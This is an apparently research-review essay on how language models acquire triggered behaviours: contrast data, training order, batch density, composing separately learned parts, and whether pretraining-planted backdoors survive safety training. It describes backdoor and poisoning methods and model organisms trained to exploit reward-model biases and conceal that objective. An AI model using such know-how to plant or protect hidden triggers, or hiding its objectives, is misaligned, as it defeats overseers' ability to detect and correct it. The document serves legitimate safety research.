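Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalizing large weights. Their model has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. The two always occur together in the triggered examples, so either could account for the behavior, and the penalty determines which one the model relies on. A network presumably represents a whole task much more strongly than a single name, so predicting the behavior from the task requires a much smaller weight. The model therefore links the behavior to the task. When the user later asks an ordinary question, the task is absent and the behavior doesn't appear, even with the trigger.

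Contrast examples contain the task without the behavior, which makes that explanation fit badly. Let n_t be the number of triggered examples and n_c the number of contrast examples. The fraction of the teacher's behavior that the student attributes to the trigger is then

L = 1 / (1 + C/n_t + C/(A + q n_c))

Here q measures how closely the contrast examples match the triggered task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The penalty acts like A extra examples of the task without the behavior and C extra examples of the trigger without the behavior. A is much smaller than C because the task is the stronger feature.

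Clarke and colleagues chose A = 50 and C = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, training on 5,000 triggered examples alone gives L ≈ 0.03, and adding 100,000 fully matching contrast examples raises L to 0.76. Unlimited contrast data would raise L only to 0.77 because the term C/n_t remains, which is why a minimum number of triggered examples is necessary. If q is 0, adding contrast data does not change L.

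The formula also predicts that, in a dataset of fixed size, L is highest at an intermediate share of triggered examples. The best share is a half for perfectly matched contrast data, and it falls as q falls. The German experiment did peak at an intermediate share, 30% to 35%. For the formula to give that result, q would have to be only about 0.2 to 0.3, even though the two kinds of prompt used the same templates. The exact location of the peak may therefore depend on things the formula leaves out.

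Measurements inside the network support the basic idea. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved the model's hidden state in the direction that an instruction to answer in German moves it. In one of the later layers, the instruction itself moves it 736 units. A student trained only on triggered lists had moved 100 units in this direction on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names, although it never answered in German. A student trained on a mixture had moved 600 units with Michael, and its shift with other names was almost perpendicular to this direction. These results are consistent with the first student having learned a weak tendency across all prompts and the second a strong one tied to the name. However, the comparison involves only one student of each kind.

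Gemma-3-4b-it doesn't fit the account. Like Qwen3-8B, it learned nothing from 15,000 triggered lists alone, even after five times as much training. But with 50,000 different lists it began to answer in German when the prompt included the name Michael, and with 200,000 it did so every time. It never answered in German without the name, despite having seen no contrast examples. The formula predicts almost no effect from any number of triggered examples alone. Qwen3-8B also learned without contrast examples if the experimenters added the name to the prompts after the teacher had written its lists. In another experiment, increasing the number of both triggered and contrast examples lowered activation from 70% to 26%, although the formula predicts a rise. Clarke and colleagues call the account a simplified hypothesis, which seems fair. It explains why contrast examples can help, but not when a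 model can learn without them.

### A two-weight example of order

The formula does not include training order, because ridge regression fits all the data at once. An even simpler model can illustrate what might happen if triggered and ordinary examples came in separate blocks, but this illustration is not an experimental result.

Suppose the strength of a behavior is

output = 3a + b·z

where a is the weight on the task, b is the weight on the trigger, and z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The 3 makes the task the stronger feature. Triggered examples have a target of 1 and contrast examples a target of 0. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent on the squared error runs until each block fits perfectly.

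In a triggered block, each update changes a three times as much as b, because a has three times as much influence on the output. Training stops at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, where the output is 3(0.3) + 0.1 = 1. In a contrast block, only a can change, and it goes to zero. The table shows the results of different orders.

| Training | a | b | Output with trigger | Output without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
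| Contrast, then triggered | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Triggered, then contrast | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten alternating rounds, ending on contrast | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

Training in two separate blocks doesn't produce a proper trigger in either order. If the contrast examples come first, they have no effect because the untrained model already outputs 0, and the triggered block then makes the behavior appear almost everywhere. If the contrast examples come last, they remove the behavior from ordinary prompts but also remove most of it from triggered prompts. Only joint training has to satisfy both targets at once, which requires a = 0 and b = 1.

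The example also reproduces the failure of training on triggered examples alone. On a question unrelated to the training task, the 3a term drops out, so the output with the trigger is b. After training on any number of triggered examples alone, b is 0.1. For these feature strengths, the ridge formula also gives 0.1 as its penalty shrinks towards zero.

Alternating between triggered and contrast blocks gradually closes the gap. Each triggered block moves b a tenth of the way to 1, and each contrast block resets a to zero and leaves b unchanged. After k rounds, ending on contrast, the output is 1 − 0.9^k with the trigger and zero without it. Ten rounds give 0.65 with the trigger, and 22 give 0.90. If training stops just before the last contrast block, the output is 1 with the trigger and 0.9^k without it. A checkpoint from the end of a triggered block would therefore overstate how specific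 the behavior was to its trigger.

Mathematicians know this process as alternating projections, because each block moves the weights to the nearest point that fits its own data. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, used this connection to study linear models that learn a series of compatible tasks. When T tasks with d weights recur in a fixed cycle, they prove that forgetting after m stages is at most

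T² × min(1/√m, d/m)

Forgetting here means error on earlier tasks. The weights themselves, in contrast, can approach the joint-training solution arbitrarily slowly. This matters for a trigger because its effect on unrelated questions depends on b itself, not just on how well the model fits its training tasks. If the task's strength in the example were 10 instead of 3, each round would close only about 1% of the gap in b.

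Random task order helps in these linear models. It let Evron and colleagues remove the factor T² from their bound. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that forgetting shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows, even when each task appears only once in a random sequence. So the benefit of shuffling in these models doesn't come only from repeating old tasks. The students learned German from a single pass through a million lists, which is consistent with this, although the proof doesn't cover networks like theirs.

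### Why ordinary training may leave a trigger alone

In the example, the gradient for b is the prediction error multiplied by z. When the trigger is absent, z is zero, so b receives no gradient. Once joint training has reached a = 0 and b = 1, any amount of further training on contrast examples leaves the triggered behavior intact. Training on ordinary examples with new targets could change a, and therefore the output on that task, but not b. This is one reason a backdoor might survive later training that never includes its trigger.

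In a real network, a prompt with a different name may partly activate the features that the model uses for Michael. If another name set z to 0.2 in the example, ordinary prompts with that name, in a task where a plays no part, would reduce b 4% as fast as prompts with the trigger. That is slow, but later training can be very long. Weight decay also shrinks weights that receive no gradient.

Even continued training on a good mixture may not preserve the behavior. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights on mixed lists, all nine runs learned to answer Michael in German, but six later stopped completely while still training on the same data. None of nine LoRA runs stopped over 20 epochs. The LoRA runs used different learning rates from the full fine-tuning runs, so full fine-tuning may not be responsible. The two-weight model can't explain such a collapse.

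The optimizer matters too. Gemma learned the German response reliably with AdamW but never with plain gradient descent. In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B learned a little of the old-fashioned persona with plain gradient descent but did not tie it to the name. Clarke and colleagues caution that the plain gradient descent runs may simply have trained too little.

A possible reason is that AdamW rescales its updates so that weights with small gradients still take sizable steps. In the example, if a and b always took equal steps, a triggered block would end with both at 0.25. The triggered output after k alternating rounds would be 1 − 0.75^k, which is 0.94 after ten rounds instead of 0.65. This kind of optimizer makes a model more likely to learn a weak feature, such as a name, when a strong one is also present.

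### Has anyone varied both the mixture and the sequence?

Clarke and colleagues changed the contents of the training set but not its order, so their results show that contrast examples can be necessary, but not that they must be mixed with the triggered ones. The two-weight model suggests that separate blocks would work badly, though this is still only a prediction. A first block of contrast lists should have little effect, because the original model wrote those lists and so has little to learn from them.

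Souly and colleagues varied when triggered examples appeared in training, but their experiments don't show whether a trigger is learned better when these examples are mixed with ordinary ones or separated from them. In their fine-tuning data, every harmful request with a trigger had a counterpart without one, which the model had to refuse. When they moved the triggered examples to the start or end of training, they moved the counterparts too, so the two were never separated.

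Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) make the nearest comparison in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, training that can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In one version they mixed the code with harmless conversations, and in the other they trained on the code first and the conversations afterwards. They tested each version with and without a coding cue, a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string.

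When 20% of the mixed data was insecure code, 22.3% of answers were harmful with the cue and almost none were harmful without it. When training on the code was followed by training on 10,000 harmless conversations, 0.41% of answers were harmful with the cue, still about ten times the rate without it. The difference is in the same direction as in the two-weight example, where joint training leaves a strong trigger and ending with a block of contrast examples leaves a weak one.

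It isn't a controlled test of order, however. Dubiński and colleagues varied the proportion of code in their mixtures and the number of conversations in their sequences, so the two versions didn't share a fixed dataset. They never put the conversations first. The conversations also differed from the code in both format and subject, which made them poor contrast examples by the standards of the number-list experiments. A controlled test would train models on the same triggered and closely matched contrast examples in four orders: shuffled, in alternating blocks, with all the triggered examples first, and with all the contrast examples first. It would use a constant learning rate and measure activation and leakage on the training task and on unrelated questions.

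### How densely can triggered examples be packed?

Mixing also depends on how triggered examples are divided among batches, since a hundred of them could be spread a few per batch or put nearly all in one. Souly and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of triggered text in a batch from 10% to 50%, and used such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

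At a given density, the gap between triggered batches had little effect on how many triggered examples the model needed to reach a given activation rate. With denser batches, the model needed more triggered examples to reach the same rate, but slightly fewer training steps.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on triggered data to learn the trigger. All the examples in one batch produce a single update, calculated from the same weights. If the examples are spread over several batches, each update can correct what the previous ones left unlearned. Putting them in one batch makes its update more reliable, but much of the information they provide is redundant. Souly and colleagues did not test this hypothesis separately, and they saw the effect only when batches contained many triggered examples.

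Batches can also contain too few triggered examples. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of number lists, a small proportion of them triggered, using different batch sizes. At the three smallest sizes, there was on average at most one triggered list for every three batches, and no run learned to answer in German. At the largest size, there was slightly more than one per batch, and all three runs gave at least some German answers. If only the number of updates containing triggered lists mattered, the small batches should have worked better, because they spread those lists over more updates. Perhaps the ordinary updates in between undid too much of what the model had learned from each triggered list. There were few runs, and their results were uneven. One triggered list per batch also isn't a strict minimum, because with three times as many triggered lists, the model learned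 well with about one for every two batches.

Pythia also learned the language switch from batches made up entirely of triggered documents. After four such batches, each of three checkpoints had a high activation rate and still didn't switch languages without the trigger. Souly and colleagues had inserted the trigger at a random point in each English document and translated only the 300 tokens that followed. The English text before the trigger showed the model what to do without it, so most documents probably contained examples of both ordinary and triggered behavior. Whether triggered and ordinary examples are "mixed" may therefore depend on what each example contains as well as how a developer arranges them.

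## Can parts learned separately combine into one triggered behavior?

To show a triggered behavior, a model must recognize the trigger, be able to perform the behavior, and have learned a rule connecting them. Qwen3-8B could already recognize the name Michael and write German before Clarke and colleagues trained it, so they only had to teach it the rule. A developer who wanted to teach all three parts could use complete examples from the start, or could first teach the parts separately, then train on them jointly, and finally replay the earlier material so that the model doesn't forget it.

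Nobody seems to have compared this three-step procedure with shuffled training on a triggered behavior. Experiments on facts, skills and written rules test individual steps, and they support joint training and replay more strongly than they support teaching the parts separately first.

### Learning the rule from a description

A model can learn the rule behind a triggered behavior without seeing examples of the behavior. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one named Pangolin that was said to answer in German. It then gave the models ordinary questions along with a chatbot's name. The training data contained no answers from Pangolin and the prompt didn't mention German, so answering in German required out-of-context reasoning, which means acting on information that appears in the training data but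 not in the prompt.

After fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17%. Acting on the descriptions was harder than recalling them, which even small models could do when asked.

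In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. The model had to combine one document linking the company to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best model averaged 9% across the seven tasks. With one particular prompt, however, GPT-3 models usually answered in German when they should have.

Berglund and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning (RL) after training on the descriptions. LLaMA-7B wrote film reviews as Pangolin and earned up to one point for a positive tone and ten for writing in German. Models trained on the Pangolin descriptions came to write in German 88% of the time, while models whose training data left them out never found the larger reward. The descriptions led the model to try German, which RL could then reinforce.

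This is good evidence that teaching a rule first can help a later stage. But the trained model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots. The reward never penalized German, so RL did not train the model to use it only for Pangolin.

### The two-hop curse

Suppose a model learns from one document that a name refers to a certain persona, and from another that this persona speaks German. The model has to combine these facts before the name can trigger replies in German.

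Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this kind of chaining with pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. They then tested the models on combined questions about another 243 pairs. The models knew the individual facts and could usually answer if they wrote out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues named this failure the two-hop curse.

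The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. They could also combine a new fact with one they already knew from pretraining. For example, after learning a person's favorite programming language, they could sometimes name its creator. Accuracy on these questions averaged about 20%, compared with about 65% on the pretrained fact alone. The models therefore failed completely only when fine-tuning taught both facts in separate documents.

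Balesni and colleagues suggest that learning "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output Hay, while the next step needs Hay as an input. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found evidence for this explanation. Shi taught models changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked questions such as who leads that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 answered 30% of these questions correctly, compared with 54% for the original model answering the same kind of question from its own knowledge.

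Shi then replaced the fine-tuned model's internal representation of "the person's country" with the one the original model formed when reading the new country's name. This roughly doubled accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions. Training the model to make the two representations match raised accuracy on the main test to 71%. The model could already perform the second step, but ordinary fine-tuning had not put the new fact in a form that step could use.

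*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a simpler remedy in synthetic tasks: adding training examples that map each intermediate item to itself. Without these examples, a network can learn the two facts using unrelated features and then fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that combination also fails when the second step differs from those in the combined training examples, even if the model has learned the fact that step requires.

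If these results carry over, a model taught a trigger and a behavior separately will combine them only when it learns both using the same internal representation of whatever connects them. Training on examples that contain both the trigger and the behavior avoids this requirement because the model can link the two directly.

### Skills that work alone but not together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) is the closest study of all three steps. Each skill is a short block of learned input vectors placed before the prompt, while the model's own weights stay fixed. One block makes the model shift a string of digits to the left, and another makes it swap the digits in each neighboring pair. Shifting 26647378 gives 66473782, and swapping each pair then gives 66747328.

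The experimenters trained the skills separately, and almost all worked well alone. When they put two blocks in the same prompt, average accuracy was at most 7.6% on each of the seven models. When they ran the skills in two calls, using the first call's output as the second's input, it was at least 88.2%.

Joint training fixed many of the failures, but it adapted the retrained skill to one particular partner. On two Qwen models, retraining one skill beside its partner raised median accuracy to 98.0% and 95.3%. When the experimenters replaced the partner with another block trained for the same operation, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though the new block worked well alone.

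In joint training, a model could also learn a combination but lose one of the original skills. After the experimenters retrained one block on eight combined examples per pair, its median accuracy on its own task was 0.9% to 23.0%, depending on the set-up. When they also included examples of the original task, known as replay, the median was 88.9% to 99.0%. This version used twice as many examples, so the comparison overstates what replay would achieve with the same number of examples. Replay did not consistently improve performance on the combined task.

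*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found separate training unnecessary. RL on single skills brought little or no improvement on tasks that chained different skills, while RL on the chained tasks improved performance on those tasks and worked about as well for the single skills as training on them directly. Separate training was more successful in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), where models learned skills through written reasoning in a format designed to combine, then beat the baselines on combined tasks without having seen a combined example. Written intermediate steps also made the two-hop questions answerable, so this method may not help with a behavior that has to appear without reasoning first.

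### A tag that changes later learning

Learning about a trigger can also affect how much a model learns from later text that contains it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions that said an alias stood for a famous person, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition was tagged with one of two random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

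The second stage trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other, but on no questions about them. The model later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second without any special training method.

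This supports the idea that a cue can acquire a meaning before a model learns anything else from it, but it doesn't show that the cue has to come first. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on the data from both stages together, the effect was just as strong. On direct questions about who an alias stood for, the two-stage model learned more from a new tag than from the reliable one. The researchers can't explain this anomaly, which joint training removed.

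One possible mechanism involves the order term from the two-step calculation earlier. Averaged over the two orders of batches A and B, that term is

(η²/2)(H_B g_A + H_A g_B) = (η²/2) ∇(g_A · g_B)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and g_A · g_B is large when the two batches' gradients are large and point in the same direction. Taking small steps in random order therefore nudges the model towards weights at which learning from one batch also helps with the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, gradients from reliably tagged definitions aligned better with gradients from the matching questions. The effect weakened as batches grew and essentially disappeared when each update used all the data. But large batches made the model worse at everything, so the batch-size result is only weak evidence for the mechanism.

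### Documents followed by demonstrations

To build the model organism in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on documents describing supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then used SFT and RL to teach it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Each bias resembles a triggered behavior, since a request for a salad dressing might elicit a recipe with chocolate. The documents describe what to do in each situation, and the later training teaches the model to do it.

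Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO in place of SFT and RL. They left five of the documented biases out of the DPO data. DPO made the model more likely to exploit both the demonstrated biases and these five. A final round of DPO taught the model to conceal its objective. It then almost never confessed under automated questioning, but still exploited the biases about as often as before.

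When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the first round of DPO with SFT on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the demonstrated biases more but the other five less than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect that their filter missed some answers that could have exploited one of those five biases but didn't. SFT would have taught the model to imitate those answers. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so a pair in which neither shows the bias doesn't discourage it.

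Sheshadri and colleagues tested the model after each stage, so they measured the effect of documents alone. They report no run with demonstrations alone or with the stages reversed. The five biases that DPO did not demonstrate suggest that the documents contributed something, but it is unknown whether the documents had to come first.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) included the missing control. Its models assigned crews to trading voyages under an invented charter with seven clauses. One group of models trained on documents about all seven, while a control group trained on unrelated text. Both groups then trained on demonstrations that required only five of the clauses. The control group learned those five just as well, so the documents weren't necessary for them. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model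 and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents' worked examples, so some of it came from those examples.

The documents had more influence when the demonstrations were ambiguous. Baines and colleagues trained some models on documents that favored the charter and others on documents that favored the cheapest crew, then trained them on demonstrations that fit both principles. When the principles conflicted, the models followed the one in their documents about 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the demonstrations to favor profit reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%, but those models still described and endorsed the charter in conversation as much as before. A small amount of later training can therefore stop a model from acting on a rule it retains from an earlier stage.

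O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, created a trigger by adding a new token to a model's vocabulary and training the model on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave in the context the token marks. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the token in the system prompt. This was meant as a defense, so that the model would tie the risky advice to the token and behave well when the token is absent.

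Without the token, the 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 21% of the time. A model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents did so 49% of the time, so the documents reduced leakage. Documents that linked the token to a harmless habit, such as talking about baking, also helped, though less. But an inoculation prompt written in ordinary words produced even less leakage on these questions without any documents, so teaching the model a new trigger first gave no advantage here. The procedure also did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model.

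*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) separates the steps more strictly. It first trains only the new token's vectors while the rest of the model stays fixed, and then ties the unwanted behavior to the token. This would make it easier to tell what the token contributes.

### Triggers that training never demonstrated

O'Brien and colleagues also tested system prompts that replaced the new token with ordinary words. Risky advice rose from 21% to 51% when the prompt mentioned "quarantine" mode, to 43% for "simulation" and to 38% for "sandbox". None of these prompts produced risky advice before the last round of fine-tuning. The model may have extended the trigger to words with similar meanings, although the test prompts also resembled the training prompts in form.

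Betley and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in the second film. When told it was the year of the first film, in which the character is a villain, the model adopted malevolent goals. That training included neither the trigger nor the behavior, and the model seems to have inferred both from what it already knew about the films.

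Other work shows that models can piece together a rule in this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments by Treutlein and colleagues in which models worked out a concept from training examples that each contained only part of the information they needed. But such inferences are unreliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on descriptions of chatbots, then showed them examples of one chatbot's behavior in the prompt without naming it. GPT-4o showed signs of inferring which chatbot it was imitating for one of three chatbots, and GPT-4o mini for none.

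Models may also learn a narrower trigger than expected. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports tests that contradicted its hypothesis that a model would respond to any phrase with the same general structure as its trigger. High near-trigger accuracy on lookalike phrases therefore doesn't rule out activation by a prompt that looks different but has a related meaning.

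### Staged and mixed training compared

The two-hop experiments provide the nearest direct comparison. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts, then on the second facts, and then on combined questions, and ran this sequence twice to limit forgetting. This is close to the three-step procedure because it includes separate parts, joint practice and a return to earlier material. They trained another model on the same kinds of data mixed together in a single stage.

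The staged model did worse on the individual facts and on combined questions with written reasoning. Neither model could answer the combined questions without it. This is weak evidence against the three-step procedure, because the experiment used facts rather than triggers, and Balesni and colleagues ran it mainly as a check for a different test of whether the layers that store each fact matter. They also repeated whole blocks instead of mixing old examples into new ones. Two cycles may have been too few, since in the earlier two-weight example, two alternating rounds would close only 19% of the gap to joint training.

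A direct test on a triggered behavior would also have to control for the extra training that replay adds. The shuffled model should train on each example as many times as the staged model does. Otherwise, any advantage for the three-step procedure could come from repetition rather than order.

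## Does it matter how early in training the behavior is learned?

A model that learns a triggered behavior early in pretraining goes through far more training afterwards than one that learns it near the end. Timing could therefore affect how much of the behavior remains when training finishes. It could also affect how easily the model learns the behavior, though in pretraining it seems to make little difference. The effect on persistence is harder to establish, because few experiments introduce the same behavior at different points and track it to the end of training.

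### One trigger at three points in pretraining

The developers of Pythia-6.9B published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, with the optimizer state at each, so researchers can resume the original run partway through. Souly and colleagues resumed it after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. They taught each checkpoint to switch from English to German after the trigger, and used the same low learning rate for all three so that it couldn't explain any difference between them.

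All three checkpoints learned the switch equally fast, even though the last had seen four times as much ordinary text as the first. When Souly and colleagues restored the original learning rates, the model still needed roughly the same number of batches at each checkpoint. The results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where the learning rate was higher.

Their largest experiment suggests the same thing. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and randomly scattered documents that paired a trigger with gibberish throughout the training text. The largest models saw over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, yet models of every size learned to produce gibberish after about the same number of triggered documents. Every run spread these documents over the whole of training, so the experiment doesn't compare early with late placement. But it does suggest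 that ordinary text hardly interferes with learning a simple trigger.

Both behaviors were easy to learn, and even the earliest Pythia checkpoint was a quarter of the way through pretraining and could presumably write some German. Timing might matter much more for a behavior that depends on an ability the model acquires late.

### How the behavior fades

Souly and colleagues then measured how ordinary pretraining affected the language switch, but only for the last checkpoint. After five triggered batches, they trained the model on clean text for the roughly 1,000 batches left in the original schedule. Activation fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so it dropped about as much between the 10th and 100th batch as between the 100th and 1,000th. The clean text also soon corrected the model's errors on lookalike triggers. A behavior learned earlier may therefore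 be weaker by the end of training but also harder to discover by accident.

As a hypothetical example, suppose activation fades this way, starting at 100% and losing 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the number of clean batches. A trigger learned with 1,000 batches left would finish at 70%. One learned halfway through Pythia's pretraining, with 72,000 batches left, would finish at about 51%, and one learned a quarter of the way through, with 108,000 left, at about 50%. Activation would be noticeably higher for a trigger learned near the end of training, but would differ little between one learned early and one learned in the middle.

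This extrapolation is unreliable, partly because nobody has continued the earlier checkpoints to the end of pretraining. The learning rate is also higher earlier in the run, so clean text would probably weaken the behavior faster there than in the last 1,000 batches.

The activation rate at the start of clean training doesn't predict how the behavior will fade either. The three data mixtures described earlier led to different fading even though Souly and colleagues introduced them all at the halfway checkpoint. They decline to generalize from three cases. One possible explanation is that the activation rate can't exceed 100%, so two models may both score close to that even if one has learned the behavior much more strongly, and the difference would show only once further training began to weaken it. A fair comparison of early and late learning would have to account for this too.

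### First, last or throughout fine-tuning

Timing had a much clearer effect within fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and placed the triggered examples first, last or throughout fine-tuning. When the triggered examples came first and 100,000 ordinary examples followed, the trigger almost never worked, regardless of how many triggered examples the model had seen.

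At a constant learning rate, placing the triggered examples last worked well when there were at least 100. A set of only 20 had an effect at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. If ordinary fine-tuning only weakened the behavior, placing the triggered examples last should always work at least as well as placing them first, because no ordinary examples would follow them. The ordinary examples must therefore also have made the behavior harder to learn. Consistent with this, the model needed fewer triggered examples at the end when 1,000 ordinary examples came before them than when 10,000 did. Souly and colleagues call this path dependence and say they have no good explanation for it.

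This seems to conflict with the Pythia result, where earlier training on ordinary text made no difference. The amount of triggered data may explain the conflict. Pythia's batches consisted entirely of triggered documents, and the difficulty in fine-tuning also went away with enough triggered examples. Less triggered data might have revealed a difference between the Pythia checkpoints. It is also possible that a large block of similar questions and answers changes a model in a way that varied pretraining text doesn't.

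The learning rate complicates the comparison further, since the last position worked only when the rate stayed constant. In a separate experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo and the harmless language switch, Souly and colleagues needed 20 triggered examples to push activation above 80% at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. Two late positions can therefore have very different effects, because the learning rate is usually low at the end of a stage but may be much higher only slightly later, at the start of the next.

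### From pretraining through post-training

In a chat model, a behavior learned in pretraining also has to survive post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. In a small test of this, Souly and colleagues took Pythia models that had learned the language switch and trained them to answer German questions in English. This training simulated safety training, with German representing the harmful behavior. Activation fell almost to zero, whether or not the models had first gone through general instruction tuning. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the switch during fine-tuning, 100 of these examples reduced activation to below 30% but didn't eliminate it.

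An earlier study had found more persistence. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents at random positions to plant one of four behaviors. They then applied SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety. Three of the four behaviors still had a measurable effect:

- Models that had learned to produce gibberish after a trigger still did so on up to 100% of prompts containing it, and behaved normally otherwise.
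- Models that had learned to repeat their prompt after a trigger revealed more of it, at sizes above one billion parameters, than unaltered models did under a handwritten attack.
- Models that had learned to favor certain products or false facts kept a consistent bias. This behavior had no trigger and could affect anyone who asked about the topic.

The fourth behavior, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive. The altered models gave unsafe answers about as often as unaltered ones, though the trigger often made the altered models' answers incoherent.

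The two studies use different standards for persistence. Zhang and colleagues call a behavior persistent if altered models differ measurably from unaltered ones after post-training. This doesn't measure how much of the behavior post-training removed, and they couldn't measure activation before post-training for most behaviors, because those behaviors only make sense in a conversation. By their standard, the roughly 30% that remained in GPT-3.5-turbo would probably count as persistence. The gibberish result, however, is strong by any standard.

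A more important difference is that Souly and colleagues' later training directly targeted the planted behavior, which was answering in German, although without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues' post-training data was ordinary helpful and safe conversations. Their models could already answer ordinary prompts without producing gibberish, so training on these conversations did little to penalize whatever produced gibberish after the trigger.

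The failure of the fourth behavior may have a different cause. Souly and colleagues point out that a model in pretraining will continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway, because it hasn't yet learned to refuse. The model would then have learned very little about the trigger from the triggered documents, since the trigger made no difference to what came next. Training on triggered examples without contrast examples has the same problem. When the models later learned to refuse in safety training, they may have had no strong link between the trigger and compliance to preserve. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation: their models, trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run, may have been too weak to learn such a complex behavior. Either way, the models may never have learned the behavior properly, so its absence after post-training isn't good evidence that post-training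 removed it.

The format and placement of the documents may also have mattered. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as conversations, using the templates of five chat models, so the model learned the planted behaviors in a setting close to that of the later tests. They also spread the documents over all of pretraining, while the Pythia models learned the switch in a short burst. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. *Sleeper Agents* found that some backdoors survived safety training, but Hubinger and colleagues introduced them after pretraining, so the paper doesn't show whether learning backdoors earlier helps them survive.

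### Does early safety training last longer?

Developers have the opposite concern about safety training, which is that later training will weaken it. Refusals that a model learns at the end of training are often fragile, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them. Several groups have therefore tried introducing safety data during pretraining.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the timing directly. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. To the training data they added harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They introduced this material at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. Until it was introduced, the models trained only on text rated as safe.

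Under ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems to see how much safety remained. The models that started at 20% were then the safest. The order of the other two is less clear, because the paper credits starts at 0% and 20% in one place and at 20% to 60% in another. The models with no such material were the least safe after pretraining, so leaving out harmful text was not enough.

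The earliest start worked best for a different safeguard. In some runs, the researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful text, which taught the model to expect it there. As the model generated an answer, they could then follow several possible continuations at once and drop those in which the marker was likely to come next. Models that had seen the marker from the beginning gave the fewest harmful answers, both before and after the mathematics fine-tuning. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more accurately using these models' activations. The method relies on a learned link between harmful content and the marker, so it makes sense that longer exposure helped. Yet when the researchers searched for strings of text that would make each model comply, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted better than the one that started at 0%.

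An earlier start also means more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reasonably argue that quantity can't explain everything, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data. However, all the models that received safety data went on receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment varied only when the data began. It can't show whether a model would retain early safety training if the rest of pretraining left it out. It also seems that each starting point had one pretraining run and that the error bars reflect repeated sampling from the finished models, so small differences may be due to chance.

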